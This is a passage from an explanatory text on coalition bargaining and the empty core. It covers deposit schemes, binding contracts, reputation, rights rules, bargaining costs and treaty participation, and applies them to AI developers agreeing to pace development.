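The deposit must be larger than what a party would save by breaking its promise. If a party's cost is *a* and its benefit is *b* for each unit it contributes, a party that promised *c* units saves (*a* − *b*)*c* by contributing nothing. With a deposit above this amount, contributing is the best choice whatever the others do. Paying the deposit is then also worthwhile, because the parties gain when everyone contributes, and a party gets its money back if someone else refuses to pay.

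The same rule applies to the AI developers. A developer gets 3 less by pacing than by racing, so each deposit must be slightly more than 3. Gerber and Wichardt do not consider pairs that gain a bonus by leaving together. In the example with a bonus of 3, two developers who leave while the third paces gain 5 in total but would forfeit more than 6. The deposits would therefore deter this pair too, as long as the institution did not return the money to them.

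Deposits also make the threat of a penalty more credible. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, argues that a penalty must be severe enough to deter a breach and that the parties must believe somebody will impose it. An institution that already holds the deposit can impose the penalty by keeping it. It has no partner to win back and no lawsuit to avoid, so it has less reason than an excluded firm to accept a smaller amount.

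Gerber and Wichardt add that the institution can require each party to prove that it contributed. This makes monitoring easier but shifts the risk of error onto honest parties, who lose their deposits if they cannot produce the evidence. A country can document a cut in emissions with some effort, but a developer might find it harder to prove that it had not trained a model in secret.

A party's wealth still limits how much it can promise, because it must fund the deposit and the contribution at the same time. If a contribution costs 5 per unit and returns 2 to the contributor, each unit requires 8 in total, with 5 for the contribution and 3 for the deposit. A party with 40 to spend can promise at most 5 units.

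Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious target into smaller steps, so that the parties get their deposits back after each step and can reuse them. With steps of one unit, the party in this example could contribute 7 units at a cost of 35 and would need only one deposit of slightly more than 3. Short periods would have the same advantage for AI developers, though the institution would have to check compliance more often.

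Laboratory experiments on environmental agreements partly support the use of deposits. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they decided what to contribute. Groups achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective, and in some cases disruptive, when it required only some of them to join.

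Requiring everyone to join seems to matter in other designs too. McEvoy (2008) reports experiments in which members of an agreement could break their promises and had to finance its enforcement. These conditions reduced the total contribution, partly because many members did not comply. Average contributions rose significantly when an agreement could form only if every participant joined.

Deposits may help even when they are too small to make cheating unprofitable. Cherry and McEvoy (2017), in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, tested an agreement in which deposits were sometimes this small. The agreement still increased contributions, and it remained highly effective when participants were uncertain about the benefits of cooperation. Cherry and McEvoy concluded that paying a deposit helps people coordinate, apart from any threat of losing it.

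This coordination may matter because Gerber and Wichardt's procedure has more than one possible outcome. If a party expects two others to refuse to pay, its own deposit will not bring the agreement into force, so it loses nothing by refusing too. If the institution charges a small fee for holding the money, there are exactly two equilibria, one in which everyone pays and one in which nobody does.

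The experiments are less informative about breakaway pairs. They mainly test whether individuals will contribute to something that benefits the whole group, whereas in the example of the factories and the laundry, two of the parties can earn more by making a separate deal. AI developers would also have far more money at stake than laboratory participants. A deposit too small to offset the gain from racing might help developers coordinate, but relying on it would be risky when two of them could profit by leaving together.

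## Binding contracts and reputation

A firm bound by a penalty clause can leave by paying the penalty. Under a binding contract, a signatory can leave only if all the others consent, and it has to offer them whatever they ask. Bernholz (1997) proves a generalized Coase theorem for such contracts in *Property rights, contracts, cyclical social preferences and the Coase theorem*. If every contract is binding, bargaining ends at an efficient and stable outcome, even when the parties' preferences form a cycle.

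### How a veto ends the cycle

Suppose three voters choose between X, Y and Z by majority. Voter 1 ranks them X, Y, Z, voter 2 ranks them Y, Z, X, and voter 3 ranks them Z, X, Y. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, which is the same kind of cycle as in the smoke example. Voters 1 and 3 then sign a binding contract to support X. Voter 3 would rather join voter 2 and choose Z, but that requires a release from voter 1, who likes Z least, so the choice stays at X.

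The theorem relies on each signatory to a contract gaining a veto over later changes to it. A signatory agrees to a change only if it ends up at least as well off, so its payoff never falls. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, bargaining must eventually stop, because returning to an earlier outcome would require someone to give up a gain. If bargaining also costs nothing, it cannot stop at an inefficient outcome, because the parties would sign a change that benefits at least one of them without hurting the others.

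For this to work, every issue must have someone with the right to decide it, so that it is clear whose consent a deal needs. In experiments by Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, participants changed partners more often when property rights were poorly defined, which suggests that clear rights matter in practice.

The parties must also carry out their contracts one after another, each starting from the situation the last one created. If B could sign with A and C at the same time, it might make them incompatible promises, and a veto would not settle which promise counted.

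Bernholz's original theorem also assumes separable preferences, meaning that a party's ranking of the options on one issue does not depend on how the other issues are settled. The laundry, for example, prefers factory A to be closed whether or not B is running, although closing it is worth $7,000 in one case and $4,000 in the other. Bernholz (1999) returned to this assumption in an extension of the theorem, *The generalized Coase Theorem and separable individual preferences*.

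### Who signs first

In the smoke example, suppose B and C sign first and split their gain equally. B earns $10,000, C earns $26,000, and A still earns $3,000 alone. In Aivazian and Callen's account, A would then tempt B away, and A and B would gain $2,000 between them. But C would lose $2,000. If C has a veto, A and B would have to give C their whole gain to get its consent, so they have no reason to try.

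B and C can still bring A in, as in Okada's model of expanding agreements, because this adds $1,000 for all three to share. The table shows the final profits, to the nearest dollar, if the firms split the gain equally at each step.

| First pair to sign | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | $3,333 | $10,333 | $26,333 |
| A and C | $5,333 | $8,333 | $26,333 |
| A and B | $5,333 | $10,333 | $24,333 |

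Both factories close whichever pair signs first, so the result is efficient, but the money is divided very unequally. Each member of the first pair gains $2,333 compared with acting alone, while the late firm gains only $333. Even if the late firm could keep all of the last $1,000, it would have gained more by signing early.

Each firm therefore has a reason to hurry. Hurrying could hurt them if it means paying for advisers, skipping checks on a partner or accepting vague terms. If the three firms together spent more than $1,000 per period trying to sign first, the spending would exceed their gain from including the third firm.

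An equal three-way deal from the start would avoid this contest, but a firm that already has an offer to join the first pair would give up $667 by accepting the equal deal instead. Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, show more generally that in their bargaining models the full coalition cannot form in one step if the core is empty. With binding contracts the firms can still reach the full coalition, but they lose $1,000 for each period the third firm stays out.

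### When the first deal is irreversible

Parties can replace a contract with a better one if everyone consents to the change, but some deals do not allow this. Seidmann and Winter compare bargaining in which parties can keep negotiating after they carry out an agreement with bargaining in which they must then leave the game. Renegotiation always leads to the full coalition in the first case, but the process may end with a smaller coalition in the second.

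Suppose A and B merge, move their production into a single plant, and commit its output for many years on terms they cannot change. C would still pay more than $15,000 per period for clean air, but the merged firm can no longer accept, so the total stays at $39,000. A merger need not have this effect if the new firm can still close the plant, because C can then negotiate with it as it would have with the two factories.

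The full agreement therefore depends on whether the first two parties can still do what it requires. Two AI developers that merged could later agree to pace their development, even if they could never separate. But if they had already released a powerful model for anyone to download, they could not withdraw it, and a later agreement with the third developer would protect less.

### Binding contracts among AI developers

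In the smoke example, a pair's contract does not reduce the profit of the firm outside it. For games of this kind, Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, prove that permanently binding agreements always lead to an efficient outcome eventually. Their proof also covers parties whose decisions depend on others' past behavior, which many of the step-by-step bargaining models rule out.

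AI developers can harm an outsider by signing a deal with each other. In the earlier example with a bonus of 3, two developers who pool their resources earn 0.5 each, and the third gets −2.5. If all three then agreed to pace, their total would rise from −1.5 to 0. Splitting this gain equally would leave the first two with 1 each and the third with −2, which is worse than the −1 it gets when everyone races separately. The third developer pays the other two 1 each because racing against their alliance would be even worse, and their binding contract prevents it from tempting either of them away.

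A developer that expects to be left out would have good reason to oppose binding contracts, or to insist that nobody sign unless everyone does. All three also race until it joins, and an accident during those months could do more harm than the agreement later prevents.

Hyndman and Ray find a general efficiency result for three parties, even when a deal affects outsiders, because each party has enough veto power. The result does not extend to larger groups. They construct four-party games where, if the parties' actions depend only on the current situation, every equilibrium is inefficient wherever the bargaining starts. A group of six developers, like the signatories of the White House accord, therefore could not rely on binding contracts alone to produce an efficient agreement.

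Malachy Gavan is more sceptical of binding agreements in general. He argues that negotiations over them can end inefficiently whether or not the parties can pay one another, although existing models often imply that they reach the most efficient feasible outcome. Trade agreements, for example, often keep tariffs that both sides would gain from removing. This example is suggestive at best, because a government may keep a tariff to satisfy domestic producers even if the country as a whole would be better off without it.

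### What if one party can cancel?

Requiring a government or company to get everyone's consent before leaving an agreement is a strong demand. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Does the grand coalition form?* that the Paris Agreement, like most treaties, allows any party to withdraw. He studies agreements that can contain earlier ones, as when B and C's contract becomes part of a larger contract with A. Everyone covered by an agreement must consent to it. Cancelling it requires either unanimous consent or, under a weaker rule, just one member's decision. Cancelling an inner agreement also ends every agreement built on it.

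Heitzig proves that the parties never leave a full agreement once they reach it, under either rule and however patient they are. Cancelling it would either return them to a position they had all chosen to give up or take them to one that was already available before they signed. Anyone who wanted that second position would have gone there instead of signing.

Heitzig treats the division of each agreement's gains as given, so an outsider cannot win over a partner by offering it a larger share. In Aivazian and Callen's example, these offers keep the firms changing partners. If the firms always split a pair's gain equally, B would gain $2,000 with either A or C and would have no reason to switch. Developers may therefore still need a strict rule against leaving if they can offer one another larger shares.

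Heitzig also leaves out the case in which one party withdraws and the others keep cooperating, which is when a developer has the most to gain by leaving a pacing agreement. An agreement that lapsed for everyone when one signatory withdrew would be closer to his model, but the remaining developers might prefer to keep an agreement among themselves.

With three parties, the full agreement also forms eventually, apart from some cases involving ties under the weaker rule. A pair's deal ends only if at least one member cancels it, and that member cannot gain both from forming the pair and from dissolving it. Nobody has shown whether the process can fail with four or more parties. Failure would mean that the parties form and dissolve smaller agreements forever, in a partly random order.

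Faster bargaining makes several of the conditions that guarantee a full agreement harder to meet because parties lose less by holding out, as they do when they are more patient in Okada's model. Automated negotiation could therefore speed up offers without bringing the parties closer to signing.

### Promises between organizations and inside them

The analysis so far has treated each firm as one person. But a company's decision depends on an agreement among its owners or directors, who may change their minds. Bernholz therefore distinguishes external contracts, between separate parties, from internal contracts, among the members of one organization.

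Suppose the laundry has three owners who decide by majority, and two of them approve a contract with B. A then offers better terms to the owner who voted against B's contract and to one of the two who voted for it. Those two now form a majority. If they can cancel the contract, B only had a promise from the owners who were in control when it was approved, and B's veto is worthless.

The contract can survive this change if it legally binds the laundry, whoever controls the company. The owners who approved it could also bind themselves to keep supporting it. Guzzini and Palestrini report that Bernholz's solution to the empty core relies on both external and internal contracts being binding.

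Company law partly meets this requirement. A contract normally continues after new directors take over or shareholders sell, because the company itself is the signatory. A new board may, however, drop a voluntary pledge. A new owner can weaken even a formal contract by moving engineers, computing power or models to a company that never signed it. To be binding in Bernholz's sense, a pacing contract would also have to cover affiliates and successors.

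### Breaking a contract at a cost in reputation

Parties may keep their promises without a binding contract if breaking them makes future deals harder. Guzzini and Palestrini assume that firms can breach agreements freely but that each breach damages their reputation. A firm with a record of leaving its partners must work harder to convince new ones that it is reliable. Guzzini and Palestrini call the added expense *transaction costs in changing the state*, where a state is the set of agreements in force.

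They divide a firm's cost of joining a coalition into two parts:

cost = ordinary negotiating cost + ∇ᵢ(nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of agreements that firm i has already breached, and ∇ᵢ is the extra cost due to its reputation. Their first assumption is that this cost rises with every breach. Their second is that firms can replace an agreement without breaching it only by unanimous consent.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the full agreement is stable if the reputation costs are high enough. They also prove that if any two firms make a deal, the third will eventually join. The costs stop either member of the pair from leaving for a new partner, so any further gain requires agreement among all three.

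In the smoke example, suppose that each new breach costs the firm that commits it r dollars per period, and that there are no ordinary negotiating costs. If the full agreement divides the gain equally, any two firms can together earn $667 more by leaving. Both would be in breach, so the agreement is stable if 2r is greater than $667, or r is greater than about $333.

The reputation cost must be much higher to keep a pair together. When A tempts B away from C, A and B together gain $2,000, but only B breaks a contract. The reputation cost must therefore be more than $2,000, six times the amount that protects the full agreement. If r is $1,000, the three firms would keep a full agreement once they reached it, but a pair could still break up before then. If each breach cost more than the last, the switching would eventually stop, but the firms would already have wasted some of the possible gain.

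Only the damage from a *further* breach deters a firm. In Guzzini and Palestrini's calculation, the damage from past breaches reduces what the firm earns in the full agreement as well as in a pair, so it does not make staying more attractive. If a firm's reputation is already so bad that another breach would hardly matter, the firm has little reason to keep the agreement.

Unlike a penalty clause, reputation does not require the parties to agree on an amount or go to court. It also works between the two firms that leave, where a penalty would only move money from one to the other. If each has to spend $1,000 on lawyers and guarantees because it no longer trusts the other, the pair has $2,000 less to share.

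An AI developer with a bad reputation could lose partners, customers or the trust of regulators. This risk would deter a breach only if others were likely to find out and the developer still expected to need them afterwards. A developer that hoped to gain a decisive lead might care very little about future contracts.

Guzzini and Palestrini claim their result only for Aivazian and Callen's example with this particular form of reputation cost. It does not guarantee that the firms will reach the efficient agreement, since firms that have signed nothing have no promise to break and so no reputational reason to accept the first deal.

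## Rights, bargaining rules and bargaining costs

A rule about who may deal with whom applies before any firm signs an agreement, whereas penalties, vetoes and reputation restrain firms that have already signed one. If the rule bars two of three firms from acting without the third, the two can earn no more as a pair than separately, so they gain nothing by leaving together.

### Requiring everyone's consent

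Suppose a deal in the smoke example is valid only if all three firms sign it. Any division of the $40,000 is then in the core if it gives each firm at least what it would earn alone, so the firms can split the gain of $5,000 however they like.

This rule lets any firm hold out. Factory A can block the whole gain by refusing to sign, so its bargaining position is as strong as that of the much larger laundry. If each firm insists on an extra $2,000, their demands total $6,000, which is more than the available gain, so there is no deal and they earn $35,000 in total. Without the rule, two of them would probably have made a deal, and the total would have been $39,000. Unanimity raises the expected total above $39,000 only if talks fail less than one time in five.

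Bernholz's binding contracts also create vetoes, but only for firms that have signed, whereas a unanimity rule gives A a veto before it has agreed to anything.

The comparison is more favourable for the three AI developers in the example with a bonus of 3. If two of them need the third's consent to pool their resources, failed talks lead to a race with a total payoff of −3. Without this rule, a pair pools its resources, the third developer races, and the total is −1.5. The rule raises the expected total if talks fail less than half the time. A failure reduces the total by less here because the deal that the rule prevents would have hurt the third developer.

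### Which rights guarantee a stable agreement

*The social cost problem, rights and the (non)empty core* (Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal, 2017) studies one polluter with two or more victims. In its model, a right is permission for a group to sign the deal that is best for its members. Any larger group that includes those members has the same right, and outsiders cannot stop them from using it. Each group expects the worst from outsiders.

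They prove that only two kinds of rule guarantee a non-empty core, whatever the polluter's profits and the victims' losses:

- the polluter may pollute freely, so victims must pay it to do less;
- the polluter needs the consent of every victim.

A numerical example from Gonzalez and Marciano illustrates why the rules in between can fail. Polluter P has two victims, L with light losses and H with heavy ones. At full output, P earns 1,500, L loses 150 and H loses 1,500. At the efficient output, which is lower, P earns 900, L loses 25 and H loses 250, leaving a total of 625. The table shows what each pair can earn under four rules, and the total needed to satisfy all three pairs.

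| Whose consent P needs | P and L | P and H | L and H | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1,350 | 650 | −1,650 | 175 |
| L's | 1,350 | 0 | 0 | 675 |
| Either victim's | 1,350 | 650 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both victims' | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If P needs only L's consent, the two of them can run at full output and leave H with the damage. To prevent this, H would have to accept a payoff of −725 or less. But H loses nothing if P stops producing or L refuses permission, so H and either of the others can secure a total of 0. P and L must therefore each get at least 725 to offset H's loss. The three payoffs would then add up to at least 725, but only 625 is available, so no division satisfies every pair.

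The core can still be empty when an agreement needs the consent of nearly every victim. Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal use an example in which the polluter's profit rises with the square root of its output and each victim's loss rises in proportion to it. Suppose there are ten equally affected victims and the figures are scaled so that the full agreement is worth 90. The polluter and any nine victims can then earn 100, because they can ignore the tenth victim's losses. If the consent of nine is sufficient, every victim must accept a payoff of −10 or less to avoid being left out. The ten would then lose at least 100 in total, but they could lose nothing by refusing permission together, so no agreement is in the core.

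Both rules that guarantee stability have a drawback. If P may pollute freely, it will not accept less than the 1,500 it can earn alone, so the victims together lose at least 875 even under the efficient agreement. If every victim must consent, the agreement can compensate them all, but any one of them can block it. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that, in general, only an assignment of rights that gives some victim a veto can guarantee that a stable agreement with full compensation exists.

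A quota is a possible compromise. In *Stable agreements through liability rules* (Techer, 2020), the polluter may operate freely up to a fixed level and needs every victim's consent to exceed it. A version of the core adapted to parties that can choose how much to participate is again never empty. In the example above, suppose P may operate without permission at a level that earns it 500 and costs L 10 and H 100. Satisfying every pair now requires a total of only 390. P, L and H could divide the 625 as 500, 60 and 65, which is stable and leaves both victims better off than with no pollution.

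A speed limit that an AI developer could exceed only with its rivals' consent would be much like this. However, the theorems cover a single polluter, and AI developers all harm one another. In the smoke example, two polluters have the right to pollute freely and the core is empty. The unanimity result is easier to extend and holds for any number of parties that harm one another.

The result for a free polluter also depends on the victims' pessimism. In a variant of the example, full output costs L 1,200 instead of 150. If each victim expects the other to reach a deal with P without it, L expects to lose only 25 and H only 250. P still requires 1,500, so the three together would need 1,225 to stay in the agreement, almost twice what they have.

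### Barring one pair

A less restrictive rule would prevent just one pair from making a separate deal. For example, Magnan de Bornier shows that the core is never empty if the factories cannot merge. A and B then gain nothing as a pair, while C can still gain $4,000 with either of them. The total gain is $5,000, so B and C will not let A keep more than $1,000 of it, and A and C will not let B keep more than $1,000. C therefore gets at least $3,000 of the gain. One stable division gives $4,000 to A, $9,000 to B and $27,000 to C.

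C benefits because it is the only firm that can still threaten to leave with either of the others. If the rule barred deals between A and C, B would get at least $3,000 of the $5,000 gain, raising its profit to at least $11,000, compared with about $9,667 under an equal split. The choice of which pair to bar therefore largely determines who gets the gain, so each firm has a reason to lobby for a bar on deals between the other two.

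The effect is even stronger for the AI developers. If developers 1 and 2 are barred from pooling their resources but developer 3 may pool with either, the only stable division is −1, −1 and 2. Developers 1 and 2 get what they would have earned in a three-way race, and developer 3 gets the whole benefit of pacing. With a bonus between 3 and 4, pacing is still efficient, but barring one pair no longer makes it stable. Each pair takes part of its bonus from the developer left out, so the two pairs that can still pool would gain too much from doing so.

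Even when the core is non-empty, the parties may not find a stable division. When A and B are barred from dealing with each other, the laundry, C, is in much the same position as the employer in Ray's example, who hires one worker when hiring both would be efficient. If the firms are patient and the first to refuse an offer makes the next one, C gains $2,000 by closing one factory but only $1,000 by closing both.

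### Bargaining through a network

In 1977 Roger Myerson described restrictions like these as a network, in which a link means that two parties can negotiate directly. A group can act together only if links between its own members connect all of them. If factories A and B are barred from negotiating directly, the remaining network is the chain A–C–B, and they can reach an agreement only through the laundry, C.

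Gabrielle Demange showed in 2004 that a superadditive game always has a stable division if the network is a *tree*, meaning it connects everyone and contains no loops. We can find one by choosing any party as the head and working up from the ends of the branches, giving each party what it adds to the branches below it. With C at the head, A gets $3,000, B gets $8,000 and C gets the remaining $29,000. With A at the head, B gets $8,000, C gets the $28,000 it adds to B's profit, and A gets the remaining $4,000.

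This works because a connected group receives the worth of the whole branch under its highest member, minus the worth of any branches below the group. Superadditivity ensures this difference is at least what the group could earn alone. Linking A and B directly would create a loop, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The same method can stabilize the earlier four-party example, in which all four together can earn 10; B, C and D together can earn 8; and A can earn 5 with any one or two of the others. If they can negotiate only along the chain A–B–C–D, a division of 2, 3, 2.5 and 2.5 is stable, because A can no longer make a deal with C or D without B. B must get at least 3, because A can get at most 2 and A and B could earn 5 together.

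Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn tested how communication links affect three-person bargaining in *How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (2003). Restricting who could talk to whom had a strong effect, though not always the one theory predicted. Their findings suggest that parties with weaker alternatives benefit from restrictions, especially if the others have to communicate through them. Parties with stronger alternatives do better when communication is more public, because this encourages the others to bid against one another.

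Private talks may also make it easier to leave someone out. In a laboratory experiment on lasting coalitions, Baron, Bowen and Nunnari found that private communication led to more majority coalitions and fewer coalitions that included everyone. Coalitions were more common and lasted longer with either private or public communication than with no communication. Requiring AI developers to hold safety talks with all parties present might therefore help without banning any deal, although two companies could easily evade the rule.

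Ruling out a pair completely might not be necessary. *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) reports that participants in another laboratory experiment ignored the weakest coalition. If bargainers in general overlook a pair that can earn relatively little, making its deal less attractive could have some of the same effect as a ban.

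### Do bargaining costs help or hurt?

Lawyers, negotiations and inspections make every deal more expensive, and economists disagree about whether these costs make an empty core more or less likely. Coase ended his 1981 reply by saying that a world without transaction costs is worth studying only as a step towards studying the real one. Guzzini and Palestrini think he was suggesting that the empty core would disappear, or at least matter less, if bargaining were costly.

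Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 with a counterexample. They assumed that a deal among x parties costs xᵏ, with k greater than 1, so costs rise faster than the number of parties. One justification is that two parties need one line of communication, three need three, and four need six. Under this assumption, bargaining costs make an empty core more likely.

Guzzini and Palestrini then worked out what happens for other values of k. If k is 0, every deal has the same fixed cost, such as a notary's fee. If k is 1, each party adds the same amount to the cost, and if k is between 0 and 1, each new party adds less than the one before. The table applies these assumptions to the smoke example, with costs in units of $100. Without these costs, the three firms are $1,000 short of the total they need to satisfy every pair.

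| k | Cost of a pair deal | Cost of the three-way deal | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 | $900 | $1,300 |
| 1 | $200 | $300 | $1,000 |
| 1/2 | $141 | $173 | $961 |
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $950 |

The result depends on how much a pair deal costs compared with the three-way deal. If these costs are t₂ and t₃, then

shortfall = $1,000 + t₃ − 1.5t₂.

Costs therefore help if the three-way deal costs less than one and a half times as much as a pair deal, and hurt if it costs more. At k = 1, the ratio is one and a half and the costs make no difference. If the pairs have different costs, costs help when the three pair costs add up to more than twice the cost of the three-way deal, and hurt when they add up to less.

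Bargaining costs that rise quickly with the number of parties can also destabilize an otherwise stable agreement. In Robson's version of the example, the two factories can earn only $12,000 together, and the core is non-empty without bargaining costs. Suppose a deal between two firms costs $720 and a deal among all three costs $1,620 (k = 2). Satisfying every pair then requires $40 more than the three firms can earn together after costs, so the core is empty.

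Guzzini and Palestrini report that Aivazian and Callen conceded their own assumption was not "necessarily more reasonable than, say concavity", so the two papers do not contradict each other. Drafting a contract for three firms may cost little more than drafting one for two, but getting three boards to agree on every clause could take much longer, so k could easily differ between negotiations.

### Costs that fill an empty core

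Robson proves that any three-party game has a non-empty core under some set of positive bargaining costs, even if larger deals must cost at least as much as smaller ones. He chooses a cost for the three-way deal that leaves some gain, then sets the cost of pair deals high enough that no pair can obtain more than two-thirds of that gain. In the smoke example, the three-way deal costs $3,000 and each pair deal costs $2,667. A pair then gains $1,333 in total, and all three firms together gain $2,000. The only stable division gives each firm $667 more than it would earn alone.

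The agreement is stable, but the firms earn only $37,000 after costs. Without costs, even the inefficient deal between two of them would have produced a total of $39,000. Costs lower than Robson's could also make the agreement stable, but if the three-way deal must cost at least as much as a pair deal, it has to cost at least $2,000 for the core to be non-empty, which leaves the firms with at most $38,000. Costs like these may help explain why an agreement holds, but introducing them for that purpose would make no sense here.

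Raising the cost of pair deals alone would make more sense. A fee of $667 on each pair deal, with no fee on the three-way deal, would be just enough to make the core non-empty. This fee equals the smallest effective penalty, but the firms would not need to sign a penalty clause first. Nobody would pay it if the three-way deal went ahead. An approval process that delayed pair deals would have a similar effect, as long as the three firms could avoid it by acting together.

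For the AI developers, the two kinds of deal involve different work. Two who pool their resources have to combine their teams and computing systems, while three who pace have to check one another's compliance. If these tasks cost t₂ and t₃ in total, pacing is stable only if

b ≤ 2 + t₂ − ⅔t₃,

where b is the bonus from pooling. With no costs, this is the earlier threshold of 2. If combining two developers costs 0.5 and monitoring all three costs 0.6, the threshold is 2.1. If monitoring costs 1.2, the threshold falls to 1.7, and an agreement that would have been stable without costs may fail.

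How developers organize inspections can affect stability as well as cost. If three developers each inspect the other two, they need six inspections. A shared inspector could do it in three, and might spread the cost of staff and equipment across all three.

### Costs paid before bargaining begins

These calculations assume that a firm pays only for the deal it signs. But some costs, such as hiring advisers or studying the damage, come before anyone has made an offer. A firm cannot recover this money by choosing one deal over another, so these costs do not discourage two firms from making a separate deal. The shortfall in the smoke example therefore remains $1,000.

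Early costs can also prevent bargaining altogether. In 2006 Luca Anderlini and Leonardo Felli showed that this can happen with only two parties, even when the gain from an agreement exceeds their combined preparation costs. A party stays away if it expects its share of the gain to be less than its own cost. The other party might offer to cover the difference, but negotiating that payment can also require preparation.

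Suppose A must spend $2,000 to prepare for talks, while B and C must each spend $500. The total of $3,000 is less than the $5,000 the three can gain, but A expects only $1,667 from an equal split, so it will not take part. If a rule prevents A and B from making a deal without C, A can get at most $1,000 in any stable agreement, so even a preparation cost of $1,100 would keep it out of the talks.

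## Staying out of the agreement

Penalties and vetoes bind only the developers that have signed. A developer that expects its rivals to pace anyway may do better by free riding, which means not signing so that it can race while they hold back.

A free rider chooses to stay out of an agreement that the others want it to join, whereas when the core is empty, two parties can earn more by making a deal without a third that would pay to be included. Free riding can happen even when the core is non-empty, meaning that a stable division exists. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) discusses an example with four players who each have, say, $10. Every dollar that a player puts into a common project returns 40 cents to each of the four. If they all contribute everything, each ends with $16. No smaller group could match this if the others contributed nothing, so the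 core is non-empty. But if one player refuses to join, the other three still gain by contributing, and end with $12 each. The refuser also gets $12 from the project and keeps its own $10, for a total of $22.

### The decision to take part

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson argue that earlier work on the theorem overlooked part of what "voluntary" means. In their model, each party first decides on its own whether to take part. Those who do then bargain without cost and reach the best deal for themselves. They apply the model to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. The outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

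The earlier examples show how this decision can turn out. In them, racing raises an AI developer's payoff by 3 and lowers the payoff of each of its two rivals by either 4 or 2. The table gives each developer's payoff relative to the case where everyone paces.

| Number of signatories | Harm of 4 | Harm of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0 each | 0 each |
| Two | signatories −4 each, outsider 3 | −1 each |
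| One or none | −5 each | −1 each |

With a harm of 4, two signatories would still pace without the third, so the third gets 3 by staying out and only 0 by signing. With a harm of 2, two signatories would race without the third, so a developer that refused to sign would get −1 instead of 0. Full participation is then an equilibrium, because the signatories pace only if all three developers sign.

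Greater harm can thus worsen free riding, although it also makes an agreement more valuable. With a harm of 4, full participation would raise the total by 15 compared with a race, but two signatories achieve only 10 of that gain. With a harm of 2, the possible gain is 3, and the developers can achieve all of it.

Even then, they may fail to sign. If a developer expects the others to stay away, its own signature changes nothing. Suppose it thinks that each of the other two will independently sign with probability p. It gains 1 from signing if both of them sign and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is p². If p is one half, the expected gain is 0.25, and the developer will stay away if attending the talks would reduce its payoff by more than that.

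### How large a coalition can be stable

Researchers on climate treaties use a test that d'Aspremont and colleagues developed for cartels in 1983. *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment* (Hong and Karp, 2012) lists Barrett's 1994 paper among the early applications of this test to treaties. A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would gain by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would gain by joining. Each party considers only its own move but foresees how the members will adjust their policy afterwards.

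Hong and Karp explain the prediction with a simple model that Barrett proposed later. Each country can cut its emissions by one unit, which costs it c and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. The members of a treaty cut emissions only if there are at least c of them. If c is 3.2, the stable coalition has four members. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would stop cutting. With five members, any one could leave and still benefit from the other four's cuts.

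Let g be an AI developer's gain from racing and h the harm its racing does to each rival. A group of m developers will pace if (m − 1)h is at least g, and the stable coalition is the smallest group that meets this condition. The table applies the condition to six developers, with g = 3.

| Harm to each rival | Stable number of signatories | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 100% |
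| 0.8 | 5 | 83% |
| 1.2 | 4 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 33% |

As the harm rises, fewer signatories are needed to make pacing worthwhile for the group, so more developers can stay out safely. A fall in the gain from racing has the same effect. Making pacing less burdensome, for instance through better safety tools, can therefore reduce the number of signatories. Participation also depends on the total number of developers. A harm of 2 allowed full participation among three developers but supports only three signatories out of six.

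These coalitions can be fairly large because each developer has only two choices. If developers can choose how far to slow down, a departure does not end the agreement, and the remaining members only relax their limits. Suppose that slowing down by q costs a developer q²/2 and benefits every developer, itself included, by q. A developer outside the agreement slows by 1, while each of k members slows by k. With n developers in all,

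- a member gets k²/2 − k + n;
- an outsider gets k² − k + n − ½.

Each member of a coalition of k developers compares its payoff with what it would get if it left and the other k − 1 stayed. It gains by leaving if (k − 1)(k − 3) is positive, which is true whenever k is greater than three, so no coalition of more than three is stable, however many developers there are. With six developers, a coalition of three achieves about a third of the possible gain.

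An experiment supports some of this pessimism. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players joined when the rules required members to act fully in their common interest. Hong and Karp cite other theoretical work in which coalitions with modest aims do better than those that try to remove all the harm.

### Why participation falls as numbers grow

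The stability test predicts how many developers will sign but not which ones. If the developers are alike, each would rather stay out, and they may not be able to agree on who has to sign. Hong and Karp therefore also study an equilibrium in which every party joins with the same probability. They argue that it better reflects the uncertainty of treaty negotiations. Benedick, a former US negotiator, emphasized that such negotiations can produce surprises.

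Take the three developers with a harm of 4. If exactly one of the others signs, a developer gains 1 by signing too, because it gets −4 instead of −5. If both others sign, it loses 3 by joining them. If neither signs, its choice makes no difference. In equilibrium the expected gain and loss are equal:

2p(1 − p) × 1 = p² × 3.

The solution is p = 2/5. At least two developers then sign 35% of the time, and otherwise all three race. The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of developers, with the gain from racing and the harm to each rival unchanged.

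| Developers | Chance that each signs | Chance that at least two sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 23% |
| 6 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 | 7% | 14% |

With two developers, both sign, because if either refuses there is no agreement to benefit from. With more than two, a developer can hope that two others will sign without it. If each developer's chance of signing stayed the same, adding developers would make this more likely, so in equilibrium each developer becomes less likely to sign as their number grows.

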